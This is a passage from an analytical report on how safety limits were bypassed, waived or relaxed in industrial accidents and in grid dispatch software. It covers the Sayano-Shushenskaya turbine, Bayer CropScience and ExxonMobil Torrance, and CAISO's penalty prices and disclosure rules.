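Investigators examined 49 of the bolts. Fatigue cracks had weakened 41 of them, and two had broken in the ordinary way. The threads of the other six were undamaged, which means that they had no nuts on them when the cover lifted. On average, fatigue had destroyed 65% of a bolt's cross-section. (Erpenbeck gives the 41 as a share of all 80, but nobody reported on the other 31.)

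The rotating assembly rose out of its pit, and water flooded the hall. About 12 people normally worked a shift, but more than 100 were in the hall that morning, most of them for repairs. The dead included 65 contractors. Many of these contractors were there to investigate the rising vibration, according to Engineering New Zealand. The flood cut off the plant's own electricity, and staff needed more than an hour to close the intake gates by hand.

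### The dispute over the cause

Hamill accepts that the bolts were cracked but doubts that this could have thrown the turbine upwards. He estimates that the water pushed the cover up with about 2,000 tonnes of force, while the machine's weight and the flow through it pushed down with about 9,000, so the bolts of a running turbine would carry almost no load. He proposes that the turbine suddenly lost its electrical load and its gates closed too fast. The water below the turbine would have pulled away, left a cavity of vapour and then slammed back up against the cover. His upper estimate for the force of that impact is 38,000 tonnes, enough to break 80 new bolts, which he thinks would together fail at about 23,000.

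If 80 new bolts could hold 23,000 tonnes, the same bolts with 35% of their metal left could hold roughly 8,000 tonnes, assuming they shared the load evenly. Unevenly cracked bolts would not, but the estimate still explains why Erpenbeck, who accepts fatigue as the root cause, asks what triggered the failure.

A nearby seismic station supplied evidence against Hamill's explanation. Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes* reports that the station recorded no hydraulic impact, only small vibrations that began when the first nuts gave way, 2.7 seconds before the cover broke loose. Hamill's vapour cavity would also have lasted about 2.5 seconds, so the missing impact is stronger evidence against him than the interval. But the same article notes that the official investigation never established where the extra loads on the turbine came from.

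A decade later, Hamill's *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update* held to his explanation and pointed out that two other turbines had been destroyed, which cracked bolts on Unit 2 do not explain. He had still found no record of how fast the gates closed, and he noted that Erpenbeck thought other parts of the system should have prevented such a fast closure. If Hamill is right, the important limit was the closing time of the gates, and somebody may have loosened it to follow demand faster, but this is a guess without the settings.

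### What the controller contributed and what maintenance did

Unit 4 is the best available comparison. In 2009 it entered zone II about twice as often as Unit 2 and spent about twice as long there, yet it vibrated far less and its cover stayed on. Load control alone therefore does not explain the failure. The repair crew had welded Unit 2's damaged runner, the wheel that the water turns, but had not rebalanced it. An unbalanced runner shakes the machine on every revolution, in every zone, and this one made more than 200,000 revolutions a day, compared with fewer than 7,000 in 46 minutes in zone II.

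The comparison has a weakness, because a violent cycle does much more damage than a mild one, and the cracks may have begun decades before the controller existed. High vibration on the turbine dated back to 1982. Maintenance staff had many chances to find the cracks and could have fitted the missing nuts at any time. Most likely, poor maintenance left the cover close to failure, and load control then gave the weakest turbine the hardest work that night.

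Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that control may have played a larger part in the vibration. In their mathematical model of a turbine, its generator and its speed governor, the interaction of the three can cause vibration without any mechanical defect. The model shows that this was possible, but not that it happened on Unit 2.

### Who could have stopped the turbine

The Investigative Committee of Russia, which investigated the case, said in a statement on the 2014 verdict that the plant's chief engineer knew the vibration exceeded the limit and kept the turbine in operation. One of his deputies had signed the certificate for the spring repairs, which rated the vibration "satisfactory". Two employees of the monitoring service had deliberately rated the vibration better than it was, which allowed the turbine to run. The court convicted seven people and sentenced the director and the chief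 engineer to six years in prison each.

These people had the authority to keep Unit 2 out of service before that night. That night, the decision fell to the dispatchers, who had just lost Bratsk, and to the control-room staff. The staff had an official rating that the turbine was fit to run, a monitor they were not allowed to rely on, and no written vibration level at which to act. Kolesnikov recommends that plants without an automatic trip set such a level and give the operator full authority to stop the machine when vibration reaches it. Hamill adds that operators must be free to refuse an unsafe order. Nobody has published evidence that the staff considered refusing.

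The plant could have managed without Unit 2. The plant's output that night peaked at 4,415 megawatts, and the other eight running turbines had a combined rating of 5,120. The pressure was to hold the grid's frequency with the turbine that looked most dependable, and little of it came from lost sales. Money probably mattered more during the years of postponed replacements and simplified safety rules that Kolesnikov describes.

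### Whether anyone relaxed a limit

The plant's documents all gave the vibration limit as 160 microns, but nobody stopped the turbine even when vibration reached 600 microns. A limit protects a machine only if somebody acts when the machine reaches it, so in practice this one had risen to at least 600 microns. It would also be reasonable to call this a failure of enforcement and to reserve the word "relaxed" for cases where the written limit changed.

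People also effectively waived the vibration limit, though nobody wrote a waiver, when they certified the repair, rated the vibration as acceptable and returned the turbine to service from reserve. A written waiver would at least have required someone to sign for a specific vibration level, whether 840 micrometres or another value.

Running the turbine for years with high vibration fits Vaughan's normalization of deviance fairly well, but the deliberately favourable ratings do not, because people who honestly regard a vibration as normal have no need to misstate it.

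### What a vibration constraint would have changed

The controller never received the 160-micron vibration limit, so it treated Unit 2 as being as available as a healthy turbine. Because the limit was not part of the calculation, it had no shadow price, and the controller could not show anyone how much performance enforcing it would have sacrificed.

Keeping turbines from settling in zone II would have had very little downside. If the controller could set all eight turbines other than Unit 2, seven at 600 megawatts and one at 215 would have met the night's peak. At the night's lowest output of 2,800 megawatts, four could have run at 600 and four at 100. Three turbines would have had to cross zone II to move between these arrangements, compared with two if the controller had also used Unit 2.

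A vibration constraint would have been harder to design. Healthy turbines also shake as they cross the zone, so an instant trip at 160 microns might have caused nuisance trips. Delaying the trip by 20 or 30 seconds would have prevented it on most crossings and still caught a turbine that vibrated all night. The constraint's action also matters, because Hamill blames the accident on an abrupt trip at high load. It would have been safer to bar Unit 2 from regulating duty before it started, based on its July readings.

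Such a constraint would have depended on the monitor that nobody had accepted and on a limit set by the same engineers who had declared the turbine fit to run.

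## Bayer CropScience, 2008, and ExxonMobil Torrance, 2015: a bypassed interlock and an approved variance

Nobody at Sayano-Shushenskaya wrote a waiver for the vibrating turbine, but a signed document would not necessarily have made people more careful. Managers at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, approved a variance shortly before an explosion there in February 2015. Operators at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, had less formally bypassed an interlock before an explosion killed two of their colleagues in August 2008.

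People chose to bypass the interlock at Bayer, where the unit was starting up, and to approve the variance at Torrance, where the unit was on standby. No optimizer caused either accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish anyone, reported on both.

### A vessel that had to be hot before the feed went in

The Bayer unit made the insecticide methomyl. Its waste solvent contained up to about 22% methomyl, which staff had to reduce to 0.5% before the plant's boilers could burn the waste as fuel. Heat broke the methomyl down in the residue treater, a 4,500-gallon (17,000-litre) pressure vessel.

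This reaction gives off heat of its own, and it speeds up as the temperature and the concentration rise. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes a start-up procedure designed to keep it under control:

1. Operators filled the treater to about 30% with clean solvent.
2. A pump circulated the solvent through a heater until it reached 135 °C.
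3. The laboratory confirmed that the vessel contained almost no methomyl.
4. Operators opened the feed valve and let the waste in slowly.

Methomyl that entered hot solvent broke down quickly, and the large volume of solvent absorbed the heat. In a cold vessel, methomyl would accumulate, and once the mixture warmed up, all of it could break down at once. Three interlocks therefore kept the feed valve shut until the temperature was high enough, the pressure was low enough and the solvent was circulating.

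### Why operators bypassed the temperature interlock

The plant had trouble reaching the temperature that the interlock required. Methomyl did not break down well enough at the original minimum of 85 °C, so engineers raised the minimum to 135 °C and added a heater. More than one operator told the Board that the heater could reach only about 130 °C. If so, an operator who obeyed the interlock could have waited indefinitely for the required temperature.

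To get around this, some operators bypassed the interlock when the solvent was within 5 to 10 °C of the target and opened the feed valve by hand. The heat of the reaction then supplied the last few degrees. The Board says operators had become accustomed to doing this, but does not say how many did it or how often.

In effect, these operators wanted to lower the limit from 135 °C to about 125 °C, but the bypass removed it altogether, allowing a shortfall of 70 °C as well as one of 5 °C. If they had asked for a lower setting, engineers might have refused and bought a better heater, because the written procedure already treated cooling below 130 °C as a reason to test the contents. Whether the engineers agreed or refused, a working interlock would still have kept waste out of a cold vessel.

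The Bayer team that assessed the plant's safety in 2005 assumed that the interlocks would always be active, so it did not take the practice into account. It examined 37 parts of the process in 12 days of about six hours each, or just under two hours per part. It noted that operators could alter alarm settings and make unauthorised changes to the control program, but recommended nothing to stop them.

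An explosion in the same unit had killed a worker in 1993, under a previous owner. Investigators then recommended new procedures for temporary bypasses, including those made during start-up.

### The restart

In the summer of 2008, Bayer replaced the corroded treater and installed a new control system on the methomyl unit. Changing a safety interlock on the new system required a password that operators did not have, but people with supervisor access commonly stayed logged in during start-ups, so anyone at the console could disable an interlock. The programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed.

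The new system also made the unit harder to run. Operators had received little training on it for the methomyl process, and it displayed some quantities in unfamiliar units. One operator told the Board that they were "pretty much guessing" at first. A missing valve and a broken one also upset the balance of solvents, and methomyl that should have crystallized stayed dissolved. As a result, the waste going to the treater contained as much as 40% methomyl, nearly twice the usual amount.

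The excess dissolved methomyl that was about to overload the treater also raised the liquid level in the centrifuges, and the high-level interlock correctly kept stopping them. Operators blamed the new control system and bypassed the interlock. They had some reason to, because a faulty relay was also stopping the centrifuges. Laboratory samples had shown up to eight times the permitted methomyl concentration upstream, but the staff were busy with breakdowns and did not act on the results.

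At about 4 am on 28 August, an operator opened the feed valve by hand and began filling a nearly empty, unheated treater at 1.5 gallons a minute. The night shift did not tell the day shift about this. When an operator started the circulation pump at 6:14 pm, the treater was 30% full and its contents were at 60 to 65 °C. It held 14 hours' worth of waste, most of which would have broken down on arrival if it had entered hot solvent.

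The temperature soon climbed. The operator at the console thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed, and the heat was coming from the reaction. A pressure alarm sounded at 10:25 pm. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a common problem on the old vessel, and sent two colleagues to look. The treater exploded at 10:33 pm. One colleague died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Six volunteer firefighters and two contractors needed treatment for possible chemical exposure, and the county advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

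Debris also hit the steel shield around a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984. The tank stood about 70 feet from the treater and was not damaged.

The staff could not tell the Board who had decided to feed the empty vessel. Bayer had replaced its first-line supervisors with self-directed teams between 2004 and 2007, and one of these teams decided to restart the unit. The Board concluded that management was too remote from the work to know that some operators bypassed safety interlocks.

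### Torrance's safe park and its two barriers

The Torrance explosion happened in a catalytic cracker, the same type of unit as the one at Burnaby. A hot powdered catalyst circulates between two vessels. In the reactor, it cracks heavy oil and picks up a coating of carbon, which air burns off in the regenerator. Oil vapour and air must not mix, so each of the two pipes connecting the vessels has a slide valve that can close it.

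Exhaust from the regenerator drives a turbine called an expander and then passes through an electrostatic precipitator, which catches dust on electrically charged plates. The precipitator sparks during normal operation.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), the expander's vibration reached its limit at 12:50 pm on 16 February 2015, and the control system automatically put the unit on standby. The Siberian turbine lacked this kind of vibration trip.

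ExxonMobil called this standby state "safe park". The oil feed and the air blower stop and the slide valves close. But hydrocarbons remain in the main column, a distillation tower connected to the reactor, and at Torrance the precipitator stayed switched on to comply with air-pollution rules. Two barriers were supposed to keep the hydrocarbons away from its sparks:

- Catalyst piled up on top of the closed slide valve below the reactor and plugged the pipe.
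- Steam kept the pressure in the reactor above the pressure in the main column, so vapour could not flow back.

ExxonMobil had written procedures for entering safe park and for leaving it, but none for operating in it. Staff therefore had no safe operating limits for this state and no rule for when losing a barrier required a complete shutdown of the unit.

### The variance of 2012

The expander would not restart, and managers wanted someone to go inside and find out why. Before anyone enters such a machine, workers normally isolate it by bolting solid metal plates, called blinds, into the pipes leading to it. The expander's inlet had no room for a blind unless workers first removed a section of pipe.

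ExxonMobil had faced the same problem in 2012, when engineers wrote a variance that let people enter the expander with only a closed valve and an open vent on the inlet side. They argued, perhaps correctly, that removing the heavy pipe section would endanger workers more than relying on the valve. The company did not consider fully shutting down the unit, which would have removed the need to choose between the two.

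In place of the inlet blind, the variance required staff to close both slide valves and supply the reactor with at least 2,000 pounds (about 900 kilograms) of steam an hour. The engineers had agreed in their discussions that a plug of catalyst was necessary, but the variance did not require one. Nobody had calculated how much steam would keep the reactor pressure high enough.

The 2012 entry passed without incident. The Board later compared plant data from the two years.

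| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Steam through the reactor's main inlet pipe, pounds an hour | About 7,000 | About 7,500 |
| Pressure exerted by the catalyst plug, pounds per square inch | About 5 | About 0 |
| Pressure in the main column, pounds per square inch | About 4 | 9 to 10 |

The plug was missing in 2015 because the flowing catalyst had worn a gap of about 16 square inches in the slide valve. In its documents, the refinery assumed four to five years between overhauls, but the valve had been in use for more than six. The pressure in the main column had risen because a heat exchanger was leaking light hydrocarbons into it. Staff had been due to clean and inspect that exchanger in September 2013 but could not isolate it, and the company kept it running until the next planned overhaul.

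The steam flow was slightly higher than in 2012, but it was not enough. The Board could not establish whether the steam barrier had worked in 2012, when the plug may have provided all the protection. A successful entry with both barriers in place was therefore poor evidence that steam alone would be enough. NASA had a similar problem with shuttle flight 51-B, on which a backup seal held after the primary seal failed.

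### How managers reused it

One manager individually asked five others to approve the 2012 variance. They held no formal meeting about whether it was still valid, and nobody checked whether the unit was in the same condition as before. They also skipped the management-of-change review, which should have reconfirmed the variance's technical basis and looked for new hazards.

ExxonMobil had not involved the unit's operators in writing the variance, and nobody consulted them about the steam figure in 2015. One operator asked a supervisor whether the minimum should be much higher than 2,000 pounds. The supervisor replied, "No, the engineers have looked at it," but no engineer had analysed the figure in either year.

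On the morning of 18 February, workers went to fit a blind on the outlet side of the expander and found steam escaping from the open joint. The steam was coming through the worn slide valve, which meant there was no plug. A manager rightly asked in notes that morning, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The managers carried on with the job anyway.

The shift supervisor relied on the 2,000-pound minimum and ordered a cut in the steam so that workers could reach the joint safely. The total flow to the reactor fell from about 45,000 to about 18,000 pounds an hour, still nine times the minimum in the variance, but the pressure in the reactor dropped below that in the main column. Hydrocarbons flowed back through the reactor and the worn valve towards the precipitator.

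At 8:07 am, a supervisor's personal gas alarm went off, but work continued. More alarms sounded at about 8:40. Operators began to evacuate the area and turned the steam back up, but too late to stop the hydrocarbons. The precipitator exploded at 8:48. Four contractors sought first aid for injuries from running away. A large piece of debris landed within a few feet of two tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery* reports that the refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion.

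The refinery had installed gas detectors to protect the precipitator, but they measured only carbon monoxide. Engineers had assumed that any hydrocarbons in the exhaust would have partly burned in the regenerator and so would arrive with carbon monoxide. In safe park, the regenerator was too cool to burn hydrocarbons even partly.

Opening the outlet joint also broke a separate refinery rule, under which control valves such as the slide valves did not count as isolation. Nobody had written a variance for that step. The 2012 variance covered entering the expander, and the accident happened while workers were still preparing to go in.

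### What each exception lacked

A bypass removes a protective function, while a variance replaces a rule with a document that people can mistake for a safeguard. The table compares the two exceptions on four features that might have limited the danger.

| | Bayer's bypass | Torrance's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | None; some operators repeated the bypass at start-ups | New approvals in 2015 brought a three-year-old variance back into use |
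| Stated condition | Only an unwritten one, that the solvent should be within 5 to 10 °C of the target | Closed valves and a minimum steam flow, but no catalyst plug or pressure difference |
| Substitute protection | None; staff also skipped the laboratory checks | Two barriers, of which one was missing and nobody had analysed the other |
| Independent reviewer | None | Five managers approved it separately, without a safety analysis |

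An expiry date would probably have made little difference at Torrance, because managers willing to approve the old variance again would have done so even if it had lapsed. A better condition might have stopped the job. In 2012, engineers compared pressure readings from around the slide valve and calculated that the catalyst was exerting about 5 pounds per square inch. The same comparison in 2015 would have given about zero. If the engineers had added one line to the variance requiring this check, and a full shutdown if it failed, the manager's question would have had a written answer.

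The Board thinks ExxonMobil should have monitored the steam barrier by measuring the pressure difference between the reactor and the main column, but the sensors installed at the time could not measure it accurately. It also acknowledges that an ordinary hazard analysis could easily have missed the leaking heat exchanger, so even a proper review in 2015 might have overlooked the higher pressure in the column. The reviewers would have had much less excuse for overlooking the missing plug, because managers already knew about it.

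The two kinds of exception also mislead different people. The operators who bypassed Bayer's interlock knew it was off, but the safety team had counted on it. At Torrance, everyone involved knew about the variance, and it reassured an operator who had correctly doubted the steam figure. Making exceptions more visible would therefore have helped more at Bayer than at Torrance.

Reusing an old variance can be reasonable. It preserves work that a hurried team might do worse the second time, and some of the people involved in 2015 had taken part in the 2012 entry. But equipment keeps wearing after a variance is written, and by 2015 the slide valve had been in service about twice as long as it had at the 2012 entry. Anyone who reuses a variance has to check the equipment again, even if the wording needs no changes.

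Bayer's case fits Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance better than Torrance's does, because some Bayer operators had come to treat the bypass as a routine part of starting the unit, whereas Torrance's managers were relying on a single earlier success.

### How much pressure for output explains

Two trade articles, Safety News Alert's *Pressure on production factored into fatal explosion* and Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast*, reported that the Board had concluded Bayer restarted the unit too early because of pressure to resume production. However, the summary of the Board's report does not include production pressure among the five causes it lists, which concern reviews, training, faulty equipment and the feeding of the treater.

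The Board found that operators had reasons to hurry. Stocks of methomyl were running down while worldwide demand for the pesticide made from it was rising. The missing valve was also wasting solvent, so operators needed the recovery system, which included the treater, as soon as possible. But management had set no deadline, and the staff said they were looking forward to their normal routine after a long shutdown. Many had been working 60 to 70 hours a week, though the Board could not determine whether fatigue affected their decisions.

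These pressures help explain why the team started the unit before it was ready. They explain less about the bypass, which operators had adopted earlier because the heater was inadequate. Cost may be why nobody fixed the heater, but the Board does not claim this.

The Board is more explicit about Torrance. It gives four main reasons why ExxonMobil stayed in safe park after staff discovered that the plug was missing: production could resume sooner than after a complete shutdown, the company believed a full shutdown would be more dangerous for its workers, it had no safety analysis, and it had no procedure that required a shutdown.

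Performance pressure therefore helped keep the unit in a state where an explosion was possible. Cutting the steam set off the explosion, but the supervisor did that to protect the workers at the joint. The Board attributes the long interval between overhauls of the slide valve to the timing of other projects, and does not mention saving money as a reason.

### How the companies responded

Bayer at first tried to restrict what the Board could publish by claiming that many of its documents contained sensitive transport-security information. The company's president later admitted to Congress that this was partly an attempt to prevent a public debate about methyl isocyanate. Bayer did not rebuild the methomyl unit. It spent more than $25 million to reduce its stock of methyl isocyanate and make other safety improvements, and in January 2011 it announced that it would stop using the chemical.

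The Board also recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses examine the effects of deliberately bypassing a safeguard, which the 2005 team had not considered. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2017) rated the company's action acceptable and closed the recommendation.

ExxonMobil refused to give the Board information about the safeguards on the acid tanks, and the Board went to court to enforce its subpoenas. During the investigation, ISHN's *Multiple safety deficiencies led to 2015 explosion at ExxonMobil refinery* reported that 49% of the Board's subpoena requests had received incomplete answers or none. California's workplace safety regulator cited the company for having no safe-park procedure and proposed a $7,200 penalty.

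The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that a team including an engineer, a safety specialist and an experienced operator review every variance before it goes to managers, and later accepted ExxonMobil's response. It also accepted the company's response to a recommendation that its American refineries write procedures for every operating state of their catalytic crackers (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2021).

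After ExxonMobil sold the Torrance refinery, the new operator, Torrance Refining Company, wrote a safe-park procedure and checked the slide valve's steam barrier and seal, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. It also changed the controls so that the precipitator switches off whenever the main air blower stops, which happens each time the unit enters safe park. In 2015, this change would have switched the precipitator off about 44 hours before the hydrocarbons reached it.

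## Electricity markets: dispatch software with written rules for exceeding limits

The managers at Torrance decided on the day whether an old exception still applied. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the electricity grid for most of California, writes such decisions into its software in advance. It publishes the price above which the software stops enforcing the limit on a power line. CAISO's staff can also change the limits that the software receives, and its rules call for a monthly public report on the size of those changes.

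### How the software chooses power stations

Power station owners offer electricity at a price, and CAISO's software looks for the cheapest combination of offers that meets demand without overloading a line. CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2026), the rulebook for its markets, describes several rounds of this calculation. Each day, the software schedules every hour of the next day and decides which power stations to start. On the day itself, it revises the plan every 15 minutes and sends new instructions every five.

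Suppose a town needs 410 megawatts (MW). A distant solar farm offers power at $20 a megawatt-hour and a gas plant in the town offers it at $70, but the line from the solar farm can carry only 400 MW. The software takes 400 MW from the solar farm and 10 MW from the gas plant. Raising the line's limit by 1 MW would replace that much gas power with solar power and save $50 an hour. This saving is called the limit's shadow price.

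CAISO includes these shadow prices in the price of electricity at each location. In the example, power costs $70 in the town and $20 at the solar farm, and the $50 difference comes entirely from the limit.

Real grids are more complicated because electricity spreads over every available path. If one power station reduces its output by 1 MW and another increases its output by 1 MW, the flow on an overloaded line between them may fall by only 0.05 MW. Taking 1 MW off that line then requires shifting 20 MW between the stations. If the second station's offer is $100 a megawatt-hour higher than the first's, which is an ordinary difference, removing that 1 MW costs 20 × $100 = $2,000 an hour.

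### The price at which the software relaxes a limit

CAISO caps that expense with a penalty price, the most the software will spend to remove 1 MW of overload for an hour. The real-time penalty price for a line inside the grid is normally $1,500. Removing the overload in the example would cost $2,000, so the software leaves it in place.

In mathematical terms, the software may exceed the limit by any amount *s*, in megawatts, but has to count that amount as a cost:

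- minimize the cost of generation + 1,500*s*
- subject to flow ≤ limit + *s*
- and *s* ≥ 0

Now suppose the line is overloaded by 10 MW, and the first few megawatts are cheaper to remove than the rest.

| Part of the overload | Cost of removing each megawatt for an hour | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 MW | $400 | Removes it |
| Next 3 MW | $1,200 | Removes it |
| Last 3 MW | $2,000 | Accepts it |

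Removing the whole overload would cost $11,200 an hour. The software's solution costs $5,200 and leaves 3 MW of overload, which adds a $4,500 penalty to its calculation, though nobody is billed for that penalty. CAISO calculates market prices in a separate run, where it normally values each MW over the limit at $1,000 instead of $1,500.

The penalty prices in the May 2026 rulebook depend on the market stage and the price of electricity. The table lists them in dollars per megawatt-hour.

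| Stage | Lines inside the grid | Same, when offers are very high | Connections to neighbouring grids | Same, when offers are very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead market | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Check for extra power stations | 1,250 | 1,250 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Real-time market | 1,500 | 3,000 | 2,900 | 5,800 |

The higher values apply when CAISO has accepted an offer above its usual cap of $1,000, or when its calculated maximum import price exceeds that cap. The overload that costs $2,000 to remove would therefore be unacceptable in the day-ahead market, acceptable in real time on an ordinary day, and unacceptable in real time when the higher values apply, even though the wire is the same.

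According to CAISO's *Business Practice Manual for Market Operations* (2025), the sizes of these penalty prices reflect the order in which the software may relax constraints. CAISO does not present them as estimates of damage to a line. Most of them therefore double when the cap on offers doubles. If offers rose and the penalties did not, the software would relax line limits sooner.

The ranking alone does not determine which penalty the software incurs, however. In real time, the penalty for failing to meet 1 MW of demand is $1,450, slightly less than the $1,500 for overloading a line by 1 MW. But leaving demand unmet to avoid an overload is cheaper only where nearly all of the customers' power arrives over that one line. If leaving 1 MW of demand unmet takes only 0.5 MW off the line, each megawatt of relief costs $2,900 in penalties, and overloading the line is cheaper.

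A fixed penalty price also doesn't limit the size of the overload. On the invented furnace, each extra degree earned $10 an hour. With a penalty price of $8 a degree, the optimizer would exceed the 560 °C limit and continue to 570 °C, where the downstream unit is full. A penalty price that rose with the size of the overload would be safer. CAISO already does something like this for one type of emergency reserve. Its calculation normally applies a penalty price of $500 a megawatt-hour to a shortage of up to 70 MW, and $700 to a shortage above 210 MW.

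### Changing the penalty price

Lowering a penalty price makes it easier for the software to exceed every limit the price applies to, so the price itself needs protection. The manual's revision history lists dates and reference numbers for changes to the price for relaxing line limits, including those in July 2013 and May 2022. At Taum Sauk, by contrast, nobody recorded who raised the probes or when.

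The written price also guards against one form of normalization of deviance. At NASA, each flight that survived O-ring erosion made the next one easier to approve. CAISO's software applies the same $1,500 price to an overload no matter how many it has already accepted, unless somebody changes the price. But people can still get used to the overloads and stop asking whether $1,500 is enough.

CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2025) also lets it change a penalty price for up to 90 days if the software's results do not follow the published priorities, or if operators would otherwise have to keep stepping in by hand to prevent reliability problems. CAISO must notify market participants within one business day and explain the change. It must also consult its market monitoring unit, beforehand if circumstances allow. It may not change the order of the priorities. CAISO's *Section 31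 Day-Ahead Market* (2026) still lists the clause.

The Torrance variance had no such end date, and nobody had to explain its reuse to outsiders. CAISO's rule still has two weaknesses. The monitoring unit cannot veto a change, and the clause does not say whether CAISO may renew one after 90 days.

### What protects the line when the software relaxes its limit

The relaxed limit exists only in the market calculation. The wire keeps the same rating, and the actual flow may differ from the calculated one.

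Many of these limits also cover overloads that would occur only if equipment failed. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 65 MW. Each can carry 100 MW in normal use and 120 MW for a short time in an emergency. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 130 MW, which is 10 MW above its emergency limit. The software therefore counts a 10 MW overload while both lines are running at 65% of their normal rating. If it accepts that overload, the lines get no hotter, but the grid loses its protection against the failure of one line, which is the kind of unnoticed loss that Rasmussen described.

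CAISO's operators watch measurements from the grid and can bypass the market to order a power station to change its output, which they call exceptional dispatch. The rulebook explicitly requires them to manage flows by such means when staff have left a limit out of the software. It has no explicit requirement for limits that the software relaxes automatically, though CAISO's general duty to run the grid reliably covers both cases. An operator who takes over after the software has relaxed a limit has a harder job, because the software has already used all the relief that costs less than $1,500.

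Automatic relays can disconnect a line as a last resort. Their main purpose is to isolate short circuits, and engineers normally set them to tolerate some overload so that they do not disconnect a line the grid badly needs. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects it but shifts its power onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload too.

### Conforming a limit to the measured flow

CAISO's staff can also adjust a limit before the software uses it. CAISO's *Data Release & Accessibility* (2009) calls this "conforming" when the purpose is to bring the software's calculated flows closer to the real ones. People had previously called it "biasing", but CAISO argued that "conforming" described the intent more accurately.

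Suppose a line has a limit of 1,000 MW, and the software calculates a flow of 1,000 MW when the meter shows 940 MW. The software would pay for expensive power to relieve a line that still has 60 MW of room. Staff can raise the limit in the software to 1,060 MW, so that the real flow reaches 1,000 MW when the calculated flow reaches the new limit. If the meter instead shows 1,050 MW, they can lower the software's limit to 950 MW.

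Raising the limit to 1,060 MW leaves the line's safety margin intact as long as the software keeps overstating the flow by 60 MW. If an engineer corrects the model and nobody restores the limit, the line could actually carry 1,060 MW. Somebody therefore has to keep comparing the calculation with the meter. Staff at Taum Sauk made this kind of check too rarely after they had corrected the water-level reading.

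CAISO also lowers limits to leave a reliability margin when flows are hard to predict. If the actual limit is 1,000 MW and the flow can swing by 30 MW before anyone can respond, staff might set the software's limit at 970 MW. Power stations also take time to respond to instructions from the five-minute market, and a lower limit makes the software act earlier to allow for that delay.

In 2009, the adjustment tool applied the same percentage to a line's normal and emergency ratings. If staff cut an emergency rating by 10%, from 120 to 108 MW, the normal rating would also drop, from 100 to 90 MW, and the software could start reducing flow on the line unnecessarily on an ordinary day. CAISO listed this conflict among the situations in which it generally left a limit unenforced, so an attempt to tighten a limit could result in the software not applying it at all.

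### Leaving a limit out altogether

An unenforced limit has no effect on the market calculation, however large the overload. Not enforcing a limit therefore goes further than using a penalty price or conforming the limit. It resembles the bypass at Bayer, except that CAISO's operators are supposed to keep watching the flow.

The 2009 paper gives several reasons for leaving a limit out. Some small lines lack the instruments needed to calculate their flow reliably. During maintenance, a temporary limit may replace the usual one. Sometimes the software repeatedly predicts an overload that never happens, and the engineers cannot fix the model.

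CAISO was more cautious about the opposite error. If the software repeatedly missed real overloads, staff kept enforcing the limit even when they could not improve the model. For either error, staff could instead adjust the limit, which CAISO preferred to switching it off.

CAISO may leave a limit out of the day-ahead market for a reason that is close to economic. Some hydroelectric and gas plants can run for only a limited number of hours, and enforcing the limit a day ahead might start one of them to guard against a line failure that probably won't happen. CAISO may instead enforce the limit in real time and use the plant only if needed. This saves running hours but depends on the plant being able to start in time.

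The 2026 rulebook keeps most of these reasons and adds others, including trouble on the natural gas network. Staff may lower a limit to reserve line capacity for an area that may run short of gas, and they must announce the size of the adjustment. The list does not allow staff to raise a limit simply because power would be cheaper. But it refers repeatedly to "good utility practice", which leaves a lot to the judgement of engineers and operators.

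CAISO does not adjust the limits it shares with other operators on scheduled trade with neighbouring grids. If staff raise a limit in real time only to remove an overload that does not exist, they do not automatically raise it in the day-ahead market as well.

### Why regulators required disclosure

On 1 April 2009, CAISO started a new market in which every location had its own price. Staff had also adjusted limits under the old system, but the cost of managing lines within a zone had appeared in separate payments to power stations. Under the new system, adjusting a limit could change the price of electricity.

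In the example of the town and the solar farm, if staff raise the line's limit by 5%, from 400 to 420 MW, the solar farm can supply all 410 MW the town uses. The price in the town falls from $70 to $20 per MWh, and buyers there pay $20,500 less each hour. Only $500 of that comes from cheaper production. The other $20,000 had been going to whoever held the rights to the congested line's revenue.

Market participants therefore had strong reasons to ask which limits CAISO was changing. In October 2009, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered CAISO to consult them about what to disclose. FERC accepted that listing every adjustment in the rulebook would be impractical, but it required CAISO to develop guidelines and file the principles that significantly affected rates or terms of service.

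FERC's order grew out of a dispute over market information and prices and had little to do with safety. It still led to better disclosure than any of the plants in the earlier cases had. A trader who loses money when a limit rises will read a list of limits carefully, whereas nobody at Bayer lost money when an operator bypassed the interlock.

CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2023) divides the information between the public and people who sign a confidentiality agreement.

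| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| How far staff adjusted line limits | The public | Monthly |
| Shadow prices of active line limits | The public | With the day-ahead results and every five minutes in real time |
| Which limits the day-ahead market enforces or leaves out | People who sign an agreement | Before and after each day-ahead market |
| The value of each enforced limit that the flow is approaching | People who sign an agreement | Three days later |

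The monthly report must give the degree of the adjustments, but the rule does not mention reasons. A count of upward and downward changes would therefore be hard to interpret, because an upward change might correct a model that overestimates the flow, or it might allow more power onto a line than before. Entries in a refinery's archive are ambiguous in the same way.

The rule also has gaps. If CAISO cannot reasonably produce a month's report within two months, it does not have to provide that month's information at all. It may also delay or suspend any of these publications if it decides that they harm competition or market efficiency. This power has a legitimate purpose, since a generator that knows exactly which limit is about to bind may be able to exploit it, but it also lets CAISO decide when to withhold information about its own adjustments.

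### Line ratings that follow the weather

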